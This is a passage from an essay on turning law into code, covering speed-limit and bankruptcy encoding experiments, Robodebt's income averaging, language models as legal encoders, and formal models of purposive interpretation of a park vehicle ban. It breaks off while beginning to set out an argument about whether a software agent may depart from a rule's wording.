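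Governments and software developers tend to divide the work by area of law instead. According to Escher and colleagues, they generally allow automation where the law gives rule-like instructions and encourage human involvement where it sets a vague standard. The legal scholar Harry Surden has given this approach a theoretical basis, arguing that a program can model a body of law if the officials who apply it have so little leeway that their decisions are predictable. Personal income tax is the usual example of a suitable area. Criminal law is poorly suited because judgements about culpability are less predictable.

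*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the program that the French tax authority uses to calculate what each taxpayer owes under a tax code of about 3,500 pages. The authority wrote the program in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. The system is fragile and hard to maintain, and it may contain mistakes. Researchers working with the authority have reverse-engineered M, given it a precise mathematical meaning, and designed a cleaner successor called M++. They hope eventually to prove that the code implements the tax laws correctly.

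Such a proof, like the verdicts on the hotel, would be only as good as the encoding behind it, and people would have to check that encoding against 3,500 pages of French text.

For this reason it would help if lawyers could read the code. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language designed for legislation, includes a small study in which French lawyers read encoded law. They answered the same questions before and after a Q&A session of about 15 minutes. The questions included whether they could read the code "without getting a headache" and whether they could link it to the meaning of the law. Positive answers rose markedly after the session.

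The lawyers were much less willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required and nothing more. Many still answered no in the second round. The designers think this was because the lawyers were French and didn't know the US Internal Revenue Code, which the software was based on. They think familiarity with the law and some basic training would give the lawyers enough confidence. They may be right, but the study didn't test this. Certification is also the hardest of the questions, because a lawyer has to check the code for omissions as well as understand it.

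### When the law is already numerical

Even rules about hours and distances can be difficult to turn into code. European law requires lorries to carry a tachograph, a device that records how long the driver has been driving, and software uses its records to detect violations. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds that the regulation is often unclear. An algorithm has to do something definite in every situation, including rare ones, so programmers have to settle what the regulation leaves unclear. The paper concludes that programmers are then deciding what is legally correct, which legislators should decide.

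Suppose a rule limits driving time in minutes, but the drafters never defined a minute of driving. A lorry in a queue creeps forward for five seconds in each of ten successive minutes. One programmer counts every minute in which the lorry moved and records ten minutes. Another adds up the seconds of movement and records less than one minute. Both have implemented the rule as written, but over a long day in traffic the first program might report a violation that the second does not.

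*When logic lays down the law* demands that laws of this sort be as clear as a mathematical text, and discusses making the algorithm itself the official law, which would remove any gap between the law and the code. Law written as code can still have absurd consequences. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects numerical rules from European traffic regulations that lead to undesired results, and warns that some of these results could have gone unnoticed even if the legislature had written the rules in code or something close to it. Writing a rule precisely forces the drafter to choose an answer for every case, but she may still not check what those answers are.

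### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit is about as simple as a legal rule can be: there is a number on a sign and a number on the dashboard. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how simple it is to encode. They presented the results at a 2013 conference on robots and law, in a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

The researchers gave programmers speed data that the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius had recorded during a commute, along with a second dataset of realistic speed limits for the route. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* says the drive lasted an hour and there were 52 programmers. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they were third-year computer science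 students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. Sousa e Silva (2016), in *Robot Law*, a review of the book that later included the study, identifies the law as New York State's.

One group of programmers had to implement the letter of the law, and another had to implement its intent. The third group received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

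All the programs processed the same drive. Some issued no tickets, while another issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, particularly those who had implemented the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

A made-up drive shows how programmers can get such different totals from the same data. The speed limit is 30 miles per hour, and the sensor takes one reading a second. The car rolls downhill at 32 for 40 seconds, slows to 30 for 5 seconds, then returns to 32 for 20 seconds. A few minutes later, it travels at 38 for 10 seconds.

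| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 70 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| Every stretch above the limit, ignoring gaps of under 10 seconds | 2 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

If the sensor took two readings a second, the first program would issue 140 tickets for the same drive. That can't be what the legislature intended, but the words "no person shall drive faster than 30 miles per hour" don't establish where one offence ends and the next begins. Police officers never faced this question in the same form because they measured a car's speed only once or twice. The programmer also has to choose how far over the limit a driver can go before getting a ticket. Ars Technica reports that most police officers allow 5 to 10 miles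 per hour over the limit before they consider a ticket.

Whether 70 readings make up one offence or 70 depends on what the law forbids, so any compliance checker has to answer that question. A tolerance, however, may only concern enforcement. Someone doing 32 in a 30 zone is breaking the limit even if no officer would stop her. A program that reports no violation because police would overlook it is wrong about the law, and an agent that relied on the program would treat a limit of 30 as a limit of 35. Practical Ethics draws a similar distinction between an algorithm that gets something factually wrong and one that is inadequate because some discretion would be preferable.

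There is still a case for building in some tolerance. The Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a driver trying to comply would have received tickets. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislatures made many laws implicitly assuming that enforcement would be lenient and leave room for discretion. Enforcing such a law perfectly would make it harsher even if its text stayed the same. They propose that officials who automate one part of enforcement, such as detection, should deliberately preserve human judgement in another. Red-light cameras already make a small allowance, often a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

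The programmers seem to have agreed that something was wrong. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked them whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written, all said no except one, who said yes on condition that she could add a secret exception for herself.

The range from none to one per reading doesn't measure only disagreement between encoders, because the researchers created part of the spread by giving groups different instructions. The participants were also students without legal training. On the other hand, the rule contained a single number and the data were complete, which should have made agreement easier. Robohub reports the researchers' conclusion that seemingly minor details can make a huge difference, and that someone with real rule-making authority should decide them. The researchers suggested a standards body for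 automated enforcement, and code that anyone can inspect.

### Does it help to add a lawyer?

The students at West Point worked without a lawyer. Escher and colleagues note that scholars often recommend putting one on the team, though hardly anyone had tested this. The researchers gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code to turn into a web tool that would advise the public. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, working alone or in pairs, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of screens, conversations and messages.

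In bankruptcy, a court can discharge a debt, which means the debtor no longer has to pay it. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that are hard to discharge: debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student loans. Student loans can be discharged if repayment would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor. The treatment of the three kinds of debt looks mechanical, but the term "undue hardship" has a large penumbra of borderline cases.

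Only 2 of the 15 tools, one from each type of team, got the mechanical part right. Someone can have any combination of the three debts, so a correct tool must consider each one separately and give advice on all that apply.

One law student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. Suppose a debtor owes restitution for fraud and also has student loans she can't repay. A tool that followed the flowchart would report that she couldn't discharge the fraud debt and then stop, so she wouldn't learn that she might get relief from her student loans. Three kinds of debt can occur alone or together in seven combinations, and a tool that stops at the first debt it finds gives incomplete advice for the four that contain more than one.

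The computer scientists working without a law student usually went wrong by misreading the statute. Several teams thought it would forgive a debt from fraud if the debtor enrolled in school. Others concluded that anyone who had ever paid child support couldn't file for bankruptcy. Most of these teams didn't think they needed to understand the law to encode it.

In the mixed teams, the law students made no mistakes when they discussed the law directly. The errors arose as the teams turned the law into code. Five of the six teams wrote an outline or drew a diagram of the questions the tool should ask, but many of these were vague about what should happen after each answer. In one outline, it was unclear whether a "yes" should lead to the next question or end the session. The computer scientists still treated the documents as authoritative, sometimes over later spoken corrections. Testing could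 have caught the errors, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in it. A single trial run with a debtor who had all three kinds of debt would have exposed the most common problem.

In the one mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read out passages from court decisions and asked what each of the programmer's files did. By the end, she was writing her instructions in pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a program.

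The teams treated "undue hardship" very differently depending on whether they had a law student:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so no student debt qualifies | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from an unrelated law | 2 | 0 |
| Made the courts' standards into strict tests | 0 | 5 |
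| Left the question to an outside attorney | 0 | 1 |

None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised that "undue hardship" is legally ambiguous. Three came across the standard that courts use, but still built tools that simply asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. The two teams that borrowed a definition ignored its context, taking it from the Americans with Disabilities Act, where the phrase concerns employers.

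All six law students saw the ambiguity, but they favoured interpretations that they thought would work well in code. In five of the teams, this produced tests stricter than the courts' own standards. A tool using such a test might tell a debtor with a reasonable case not to pursue it. Only one team left the hard question to a lawyer, as Hart's distinction would suggest.

With one success in six against one in nine, the experiment can't establish whether having a lawyer makes structural errors less likely, but it does show that having one doesn't guarantee a correct structure. The participants were students, and professionals with more time would probably do better, although Escher and colleagues note that developers often build legal software on short timelines and without interdisciplinary training. The participants also didn't recognise the errors in their tools, which is more worrying.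 If the same is true in practice, asking developers whether their encoding is correct won't reveal much.

### Fortnightly income and annual averages

A program can also apply the right rule to the wrong facts. Australia's Robodebt scheme assessed whether people on welfare had received more than they were entitled to. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system used an average over the year.

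Write $x_i$ for someone's income in fortnight $i$. The legal condition concerns $x_i$. The system used

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \ldots + x_{26}}{26}$$

and treated it as the income for every fortnight. The substitution is harmless for a person who earns the same amount all year. Now take a woman who earns A\$13,000 over 13 fortnights and nothing over the other 13. Her average is A\$500. If her earnings were steady while she worked, she actually received A\$1,000 in half the fortnights and A\$0 in the rest, so there wasn't a single fortnight in which her income was A\$500.

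Suppose she claimed benefits only while she had no income, and the payment was A\$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A\$150. (These figures are invented.) She was entitled to the full A\$600 for each of 13 fortnights, or A\$7,800 in total. A program using her average income of A\$500 a fortnight would deduct A\$175 and calculate her entitlement as A\$425 a fortnight, or A\$5,525 in total. It would therefore report that she had been overpaid by A\$2,275, when she owed nothing.

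The error in this program is an unstated constitutive rule, "the annual average counts as the income for the fortnight", which no legislature enacted. The program's explicit rule and arithmetic are correct, and open texture has little to do with the error because income is a quantity. If a checker has only annual totals, it should mark the fortnightly income as unknown and ask for more evidence, since many patterns of earning could produce a total of A\$13,000.

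Escher and colleagues report that Robodebt charged people with false debts. They cite later assessments that traced its haphazard design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to reduce government spending, attitudes that may also have contributed to the lack of testing. Its developers could have implemented standards that lawyers and state officials had presented, but chose an efficient design that saved money. Income-based benefit rules look like the kind of predictable law that Surden's theory marks as suitable for automation, so choosing a suitable law evidently isn't enough to prevent false debts.

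### Language models as encoders

Encoding statutes by hand is slow. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) cites efforts since the 1970s to set out the logical structure of law, including a 1986 project in which Sergot and others wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Large language models, which can produce both prose and code, might do some of this work much faster.

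Feng and colleagues use a language model only to supply the connections between terms that people take for granted. Their method, RAINCOAT, starts with rules that lawyers, ethicists and others have written for a system such as a care robot. The model then suggests how the terms in the rules relate. It might propose that two events can't happen together, that one must come before the other, or that one is an instance of another, as drinking water is an instance of drinking liquid. In the battery example, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly suggested that muting notifications contradicts sending a warning. With that relation added, a checker can find the conflict between the two rules.

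Because language models make mistakes, the method filters their suggestions twice. An algorithm works out what follows from the suggestions and repairs logical inconsistencies, and then people who know the field remove any wrong suggestions. The second filter is necessary because the algorithm can't detect a false suggestion that is logically consistent. For example, one relation that Feng and colleagues use as an illustration treats "patient" and "client" as interchangeable, which holds only if patients are the only clients. At a clinic that also sells training courses, a rule about informing patients would then apply to people who had only signed up for a course. Newer models may well make better suggestions than GPT-4 did, but they would still need information about the clinic's courses to avoid this error.

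Constant and colleagues have a more ambitious plan, in which a machine would take in the law of wherever it operates. If a manufacturer sold the same self-driving car in France, Australia and the United States, programming each country's rules by hand would take a great deal of work. They therefore want software that can turn a legal document, such as a PDF of a statute, into a decision. Their proposal combines language models with legal decision paths, which are series of questions that lead to a legal outcome, and with Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one thing depends on the probabilities of others. Their example is an article of the California Vehicle Code, which the car would use to decide whether to start its engine.

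Probabilities suit a machine that can't be certain of the facts, but they add a choice that the statute doesn't settle. Suppose a car may operate only if four conditions hold, and the software is 95 per cent sure of each. If the uncertainties are independent, the probability that all four hold is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

Someone has to decide whether 81 per cent is enough to start the engine. The figure also doesn't distinguish doubt about the facts from doubt about the law. Better sensors can resolve doubt about where the car is, but not about whether a shopping-centre car park counts as a public road. In the second case, the probability is a prediction of what a court would decide.

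Constant and colleagues also want their system to be explainable. If the car injures someone and the victim sues, the manufacturer will need to show each step of the legal reasoning behind the car's decision, which is difficult if the decision came directly from a neural network. A lawyer can inspect a decision path. But the paper offers only a proof of principle and doesn't measure how often a language model extracts the right path from a statute.

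A wrong path can look reasonable. The flowchart that ended at the first debt from fraud was easy to follow, and neither the law student who drew it nor the programmer who used it noticed that anything was missing. Reading a language model's paths would therefore not be enough to check them. Before seeing the model's paths, lawyers could write test cases, including some about people who fall under several provisions at once, and agree on the right answers.

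## When the wording and the purpose of a rule disagree

A program can encode every word of a rule correctly and still produce a verdict that the rule's drafters would reject. This can happen because a rule's wording only approximates its purpose.

In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon retells a story about a railway station in Poland where a sign barred people with dogs from the stairway. The station master turned away a peasant with a bear on a leash, which annoyed the peasant because his bear was clearly not a dog. But Bench-Capon points out that every reason for keeping dogs off the stairs also applies to bears, usually more strongly.

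### Rules that cover too much or too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats rules as generalisations that serve a background justification. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. Age is a rough guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive (its wording covers cases its purpose does not) because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully. It is also under-inclusive (its wording misses cases its purpose covers) because it lets reckless adults drive.

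A ban on dogs can fail in both directions too. Schauer imagines one at a restaurant, where it would exclude a well-behaved guide dog and admit bears and pigs. A compliance checker that uses literal matching decides that a norm applies if and only if the facts fit the wording of its conditions. A purposive reading widens or narrows the conditions so that applying the norm serves the goal for which someone made it. The two methods agree on ordinary cases and disagree on the others:

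| Animal | Is it a dog? | Does the purpose cover it? | Literal matching | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Yes | Yes | Barred | Barred |
| Guide dog | Yes | No | Barred | Admitted |
| Bear | No | Yes | Admitted | Barred |
| Goldfish in a bowl | No | No | Admitted | Admitted |

Lawyers have Latin maxims for the two middle rows. The maxim for the guide dog is *lex magis dixit quam voluit* ("the law said more than it meant"), and the one for the bear is *lex minus dixit quam voluit* ("the law said less than it meant"). If courts act on these maxims, whether the facts match a rule's conditions doesn't always determine whether someone violated the rule.

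The maxims don't specify when a judge should use them, and other maxims support the opposite conclusion. Canale and Tuzet (2010) quote *ubi lex voluit, dixit, ubi noluit, tacuit* ("where the law wanted something, it said so; where it didn't, it kept silent"). On that view, the wording is the evidence of what the lawmaker wanted, so the bear may use the stairs.

There are respectable reasons for following the letter of a rule. In a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew explains that Schauer doesn't regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. Such rules leave people with a choice about what to do when a counterexample arises. Schauer calls a rule "transparent" if decision-makers look through it to its justification and treat it only as a rule of thumb. He calls it "entrenched" if they follow its terms even where the justification points the other way. A police officer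 who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour, and nobody else, is applying an entrenched rule. If her only instruction were to "ensure safe driving", she would have to judge each driver on the facts.

In between, a decision-maker might look for the best result in each case but count the value of having a rule as one consideration. Schauer treats these approaches as points on a continuum, so the practical question is how much weight to give the wording when it conflicts with the purpose.

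### A model in which judges revise definitions

Boella and colleagues designed their model of norms to allow purposive reading. Drawing on planning in artificial intelligence, they treat a norm as a partial plan that a legislature makes to reach a goal the community shares. Working out in advance what to do in every possible situation is rarely practicable, so it is usually better to make a partial plan and revise it when some part doesn't work, while keeping the original goal.

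Each norm $r$ has a goal, written $G(r)$. The goal can't replace the norm, because there are usually many ways to achieve a goal and citizens need guidance about which one to follow. A driver who knows only that the goal is clean air, for example, can't tell whether she should stay out of the park or buy an electric car.

The goal also limits what a judge may do. She can't change the park ban itself, but she can revise the constitutive rules about what counts as a vehicle if the change serves the council's goal for the ban.

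### Mary's bicycle and clean air

Mary rides her bicycle into the park. The police stop her while she is still on it and fine her. She thinks this is unreasonable and sues the municipality, arguing that "vehicle" shouldn't cover bicycles here.

In the first version of the story, the council's goal is to reduce pollution, and the rules in force are these:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Bicycle definition:}\quad & TwoWheels(x),\ Transport(x),\ \neg Engine(x) \Rightarrow_c Bike(x)\\
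\text{Vehicle definition:}\quad & Bike(x) \Rightarrow_c Vehicle(x)\\
\text{Park ban:}\quad & Vehicle(x),\ Park(y) \Rightarrow_O \neg Enter(x,y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript $c$ marks a constitutive rule. Mary's machine has two wheels, serves for transport and has no engine, so it is a bicycle. A bicycle counts as a vehicle, and she entered the park, so literal matching gives a violation.

The judge then asks what would follow from applying the ban to bicycles. Boella and colleagues suppose that people who can't cycle through the park would drive around it and then walk. That would add to pollution, so the ban would work against its own goal. The judge therefore adds a defeater to block the conclusion that a bicycle is a vehicle:

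$$\text{Court's defeater:}\quad Bike(x),\ Park(y) \leadsto_c \neg Vehicle(x)$$

She also ranks it above the vehicle definition. The wording of the park ban stays the same, but a program can no longer prove that Mary's bicycle is a vehicle, so one condition of the ban fails and Mary is not in violation.

With only a defeater, the program can't prove either that the bicycle is a vehicle or that it isn't. That is enough to acquit Mary. However, a cautious checker that refers every object of unknown status to a person would keep referring bicycles, even though a court has just ruled on one. The judge could prevent this by adding a full rule that a bicycle does not count as a vehicle.

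The scope of the defeater is also a problem. Its conditions are that $x$ is a bicycle and $y$ is a park, but they don't require $x$ to be anywhere near $y$. This does no harm in a courtroom, where the only facts are those of Mary's case. But in a database covering a whole city, which would contain at least one park, the defeater would stop every bicycle from counting as a vehicle, including those on the road at night without lights. Boella and colleagues clearly mean the change to hold only in Mary's situation, so an encoder would have to tie the defeater to the park ban.

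### Mary's bicycle and pedestrian safety

In the second version, the council's goal is the safety of people walking in the park, and the definitions are different. The bicycle definition stays, but two new rules replace the vehicle definition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No-engine rule:}\quad & Transport(x),\ \neg Engine(x) \Rightarrow_c \neg Vehicle(x)\\
\text{Bicycle defeater:}\quad & Bike(x) \leadsto_c Vehicle(x)
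\end{aligned}
$$

The no-engine rule would lead a program to conclude that a bicycle is not a vehicle, but the defeater ranks above that rule and blocks the conclusion. The defeater doesn't establish that a bicycle is a vehicle either, so the question stays open. The park ban applies only to things the program can prove are vehicles, so literal matching doesn't show that Mary broke it.

This time the judge thinks that letting her go would defeat the ban's goal, since a bicycle can hurt someone on a footpath. She turns the defeater into an ordinary defeasible rule:

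$$\text{Revised bicycle rule:}\quad Bike(x) \Rightarrow_c Vehicle(x)$$

Now the program can prove that Mary's bicycle is a vehicle. The park ban applies, and Mary has violated it.

This change makes the ranking more important. The bicycle defeater would have blocked the no-engine rule even without outranking it. But if the revised rule no longer outranked the no-engine rule, the two would cancel each other out and Mary would still go free.

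### Which input decides the case?

Boella and colleagues change both the goal and the definitions between the two versions, which makes it hard to see which of them does the work. It helps to combine each set of definitions with each goal:

| Definitions at the start | Goal: less pollution | Goal: pedestrian safety |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle counts as a vehicle | Judge narrows the term; no violation | Wording stands; violation |
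| A bicycle does not provably count as a vehicle | Wording stands; no violation | Judge widens the term; violation |

The verdict is the same throughout each column. The goal determines whether Mary pays the fine, while the definitions determine only whether the judge has to revise anything. In Schauer's terms, a judge who always used the power to reinterpret would make the ban fully transparent, and citizens who were supposed to get guidance from it would have to work out its goal instead. Boella and colleagues say only that the judge "may" reinterpret, so their model allows this without requiring it, but the model contains no reason for leaving the wording alone.

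That makes the model depend heavily on $G$, which whoever sets it up has to supply. In the three-page paper, the goal of the vehicle ban is road safety when the notation is introduced, then less pollution, then pedestrian safety. All three are plausible. In a real lawsuit, Mary's lawyer would argue that the ban's purpose is clean air, and the city's lawyer would argue that it is safe footpaths. The model can be applied only after someone has settled that dispute.

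The council may also have wanted both clean air and safe footpaths. The function $G$ gives each norm only one goal, and merging the two doesn't help, because a bicycle keeps the air clean but threatens safety on footpaths. A similar problem is deciding which justification to use, since Schauer notes that the justification behind a rule usually rests on a deeper one. The council presumably wants clean air because dirty air harms people, and a cyclist can harm people too. A judge who considered only clean air would acquit Mary, but one who considered the deeper aim of preventing harm might not.

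### What would the cyclists do?

The first acquittal depends on a prediction about traffic, for which Boella and colleagues offer no evidence. Suppose 200 people cycle through the park each day. If the ban led 10 of them to drive, it would probably increase pollution. If all 200 rode around the outside instead, pollution would stay the same, so the ban on bicycles would neither serve nor undermine the goal of clean air.

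The paper doesn't make clear what the judge should do in that case, because it contains two different tests. In the general account, a judge can exclude a case if the norm's goal "would be achieved anyway", and Mary passes that test whatever other cyclists do, because her bicycle doesn't pollute. In the worked example, the judge excludes bicycles because banning them would promote something incompatible with the goal, which is true only if enough cyclists would switch to cars.

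The first test is easier to apply and would excuse many more people, including a driver whose electric car emits nothing in the park. The second test protects the wording better, but a judge, let alone a program, would need a traffic forecast to apply it. I guess that most courts would find the first test more natural in Mary's case, since fining a cyclist under an anti-pollution rule looks odd with or without a forecast.

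### Who may reinterpret, and in which direction

The model lets a court hearing a case reinterpret the law after the event. This is awkward in the pedestrian safety version, because no definition made Mary's bicycle a vehicle when she rode it through the gate. She became a violator because a judge later promoted a defeater to a rule.

Schauer observes that a judge or police officer who narrows a rule seems to claim less authority than one who widens it. If a rule bars dogs from a restaurant, letting in a guide dog looks like modest common sense, while turning away a pig looks more like making a new rule. He adds that this impression depends on how bad one thinks it is for officials to use power wrongly, compared with wrongly failing to use it. It also depends on how far a legislature's silence about a case shows that it meant to leave the case out.

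According to Canale and Tuzet (2014), criminal law forbids reasoning by analogy, to protect individual liberty, but doesn't exclude "extensive" interpretation of a provision, to protect society from crime. This distinction is hard to formalise. If the park ban were a criminal provision, a court could perhaps hold that "vehicle" includes bicycles, but it couldn't hold that bicycles are not vehicles and punish Mary because they are similar to vehicles. Mary would be found to have broken the rule either way, so a checker that recorded only the verdict would miss the difference between a lawful conviction and an unlawful one.

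The roles of legislature and court also overlap more than they seem to. For Mary, the defeater in the clean air version has the same effect as amending the rule to say "vehicles other than bicycles". Roversi and Rotolo accept this in *Constitutive Rules and Coherence in Legal Argumentation*. They describe narrowing and widening as operations on whole networks of constitutive rules, and think their analysis confirms Hart's suggestion that judges who fill gaps in the law act as surrogate legislatures. Because the rules in such a network are connected, changing what counts as a "vehicle" can affect norms that nobody mentioned in court.

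### Giving the wording some weight

Jaap Hage and Bart Verheij developed a logic in which purpose can count against a rule without automatically defeating it. In *Reason-Based Logic*, they argue that rules differ from true or false statements because someone has to apply them. For example, "Thieves are punishable" can be a valid rule even though too much time has passed to punish John for his theft.

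Hage and Verheij have two objections to treating exceptions as hidden conditions of a rule. On that view, the rule about theft always meant that thieves are punishable unless it is too late to prosecute them, and the park ban always applied only to polluting vehicles. First, if the time limit were an ordinary condition of the rule, a prosecutor would have to prove that it hasn't run out, but she doesn't have to. Second, if the conditions include every exception that a court would ever make, nobody can list them without already knowing the right answer in every case, so the rule wouldn't help anyone find those answers.

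In their logic, meeting the conditions makes a rule applicable, and being applicable is a reason to apply it. Usually it is the only reason on either side, so the rule applies. With a bicycle that counts as a vehicle and a goal of clean air, Mary's case would go like this:

1. The park ban is valid, no other rule excludes it, and its conditions hold. The ban is therefore applicable.
2. The facts that make it applicable are a reason to apply it.
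3. Applying it would work against its purpose, which is a reason not to apply it.
4. The program looks for a premise about which reason outweighs the other.

If the theory contains the premise that meeting the conditions outweighs the conflict with the purpose, the ban applies and Mary has violated it. If it contains the opposite premise, the ban doesn't apply, and if it contains neither, the program reaches no conclusion. Hage and Verheij write that there is "no standard outcome" in such a conflict. The wording may prevail where legal certainty and predictability are very important, and the purpose where fairness matters more.

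Their logic treats the time limit for theft differently, as an exclusionary reason. Such a reason makes the rule inapplicable, so there is nothing to weigh. An encoder can therefore distinguish an exception the legislature enacted from an argument about purpose that might fail.

Reason-based logic repairs the most serious weakness in the model of Boella and colleagues, in which the wording has no weight once it conflicts with the goal. It also lets a judge consider several purposes, since there can be any number of reasons on each side. And it gives a more natural account of the ambulance that enters the park to reach a heart attack victim. The judge accepts that the ambulance is a vehicle but declines to apply the ban, whereas a judge who can only revise definitions has to excuse the driver by ruling that an ambulance is not a vehicle.

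The logic can also handle doubts about classification. For instance, the fact that something is a toy vehicle may be a reason not to count it as a vehicle under a parking ban.

Hage and Verheij describe applying an under-inclusive rule by analogy, even though some of its conditions are not met. Dutch law used to provide that when the owner of a rented house sold it, the rental contract continued with the new owner. Courts also applied this rule to houses transferred in other ways. The tenant's position is much the same whether the landlord sells the house or gives it away, which is a reason to apply the rule in both cases. Boella and colleagues acknowledge that Hage's later work on this logic covers both narrowing and widening rules. They claim to add the connection to constitutive rules and how these change.

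The drawback is that someone has to supply the weights. The logic compares the whole set of reasons on one side with the whole set on the other, and the weight of a set doesn't follow from the weights of its members. With three possible reasons for a conclusion and three against, there are seven non-empty combinations on each side and so up to 49 comparisons. For the park ban, the modeller has to decide how much each combination of goals matters instead of choosing a single goal.

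Letting rules refer to other rules also creates a technical problem. An encoder can write a rule whose conclusion is that the rule itself is excluded, and under the paper's definition, every statement then follows. Hage and Verheij leave it to encoders to avoid such paradoxes, and say they aren't completely satisfied with the definition.

### Learning the weights from decided cases

Past decisions are one possible source of weights. In 1993 Don Berman and Carole Hafner argued that programs which compare a new case with precedents left out the purposes behind the decisions. They used three hunting cases that American law students often study. In each, the plaintiff was pursuing wild animals and the defendant interfered.

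In *Pierson v Post*, the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when the defendant killed it and carried it off. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the plaintiff made his living by luring ducks to his own pond, and the defendant maliciously scared them away with guns. In *Young v Hitchens*, both men were commercial fishermen. The plaintiff had almost closed his net when the defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish.

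Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, turn Berman and Hafner's idea into a formal model. They describe each case by its factors, which are features that favour one side:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* (fox) | None | Animal not caught | Defendant |
| *Keeble* (ducks) | His livelihood; his own land | Animals not caught | Plaintiff |
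| *Young* (fish) | His livelihood | Animals not caught; defendant's livelihood | Defendant |

Suppose *Young* is still undecided. The fisherman can cite *Keeble*, where the plaintiff won without having caught anything. His rival can reply that the plaintiff in *Keeble* owned the land and that the defendant there wasn't earning a living. A program that only compares factors can list these differences but can't determine whether they matter. Ranking either side higher in *Young* would be consistent with both precedents.

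Bench-Capon and Sartor therefore link each factor to a value that a decision would promote. Requiring hunters to catch the animal keeps the law clear and so discourages litigation. Protecting landowners promotes the enjoyment of property, and protecting people's livelihoods promotes productivity. The decision in *Keeble* then reveals a ranking:

$$\{productivity,\ property\} > \{less\ litigation\}$$

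In *Young*, a decision for either party would promote productivity, since both were earning a living, but only a decision for the defendant would also discourage litigation. The defendant should therefore win, as he did.

Where there are enough precedents, this fixes the weakness in reason-based logic. The modeller no longer has to invent the whole ranking, because courts have revealed part of it. Henry Prakken's *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) extends the idea with a way to compare conflicting precedents by the values at stake. Chorley and Bench-Capon's *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* describes CATE, a program that helps people build theories of this kind and turns them into executable code.

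Three cases reveal little about how these values rank, though. Bench-Capon imagines a professional hunter who shoots ducks on someone else's pond and sends them to market. The pond's owner has property on his side, while the hunter has productivity and the need for clear law. In *Keeble*, property and productivity were on the same side, so that decision doesn't show which matters more. Bench-Capon constructs two theories that fit all three precedents, but the owner loses under one and wins under the other.

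Bench-Capon admits that the analyst's choice of factors greatly affects the predicted outcome, and the analysts who chose factors for the hunting cases already knew who had won. Bench-Capon and Sartor assume for simplicity that each factor promotes only one value, although they say the model could be extended. They think that when people disagree about the values themselves, the dispute is no longer about law but about politics and general morality.

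### Three kinds of park

Bench-Capon also applies values to the park ban. He supposes that a city provides parks for relaxation, exercise and civic pride, and that the order of importance varies from park to park. Exercise comes first in a recreation ground, relaxation in an ordinary park, and civic pride in a formal garden.

Bicycles promote exercise, but they endanger people on foot and disturb those who are trying to relax. Bench-Capon would therefore expect a bicycle to count as a vehicle in a formal garden but not in a recreation ground. Mary's verdict can still change with the purpose, as it did for Boella and colleagues, but here the park's other rules are evidence of its purpose. If the city keeps people off the grass, prohibits ball games and requires dogs to be on leads, it probably doesn't want bicycles either. A checker could find those rules in the same set of by-laws.

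Values also help to explain exceptions. A lawnmower is as noisy and dangerous as many banned vehicles, but all three kinds of park need lawns, so Bench-Capon would let park staff use one. A tank that the city installs as a war memorial doesn't move, so it lacks nearly all the features that make vehicles harmful, and its ugliness would be a better argument for keeping it out than the ban on vehicles.

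Bench-Capon calls this only a sketch and expects reasonable people to disagree with parts of it. He bases the ranking on by-laws and his own view of what city officials want, and uses no decided cases about parks. Where a city has only one by-law and no precedents, his method offers little more guidance than a goal chosen by the modeller would.

None of these models tests the causal claims it relies on. The court in *Pierson* predicted that protecting hunters who had merely chased an animal would be a "fertile source of quarrels". Bench-Capon and Sartor build this prediction, which is much like the one that cyclists would drive instead, into the link between the uncaught animal and less litigation. If the prediction is wrong, the formal argument is still valid, but the decision won't promote the value that justified it.

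The models also don't specify who may act on their conclusions. Mary could study the precedents and by-laws before she reached the gate and conclude that a court would probably acquit her, but that wouldn't give her the judge's power to change what counts as a vehicle.

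## Should a software agent depart from the wording?

A software agent that reached the park gate with a parcel would have no more power over the word "vehicle" than Mary has. The argument for letting it use a purposive reading anyway has four premises:

1. Rules serve purposes.
2. Their wording sometimes defeats those purposes.
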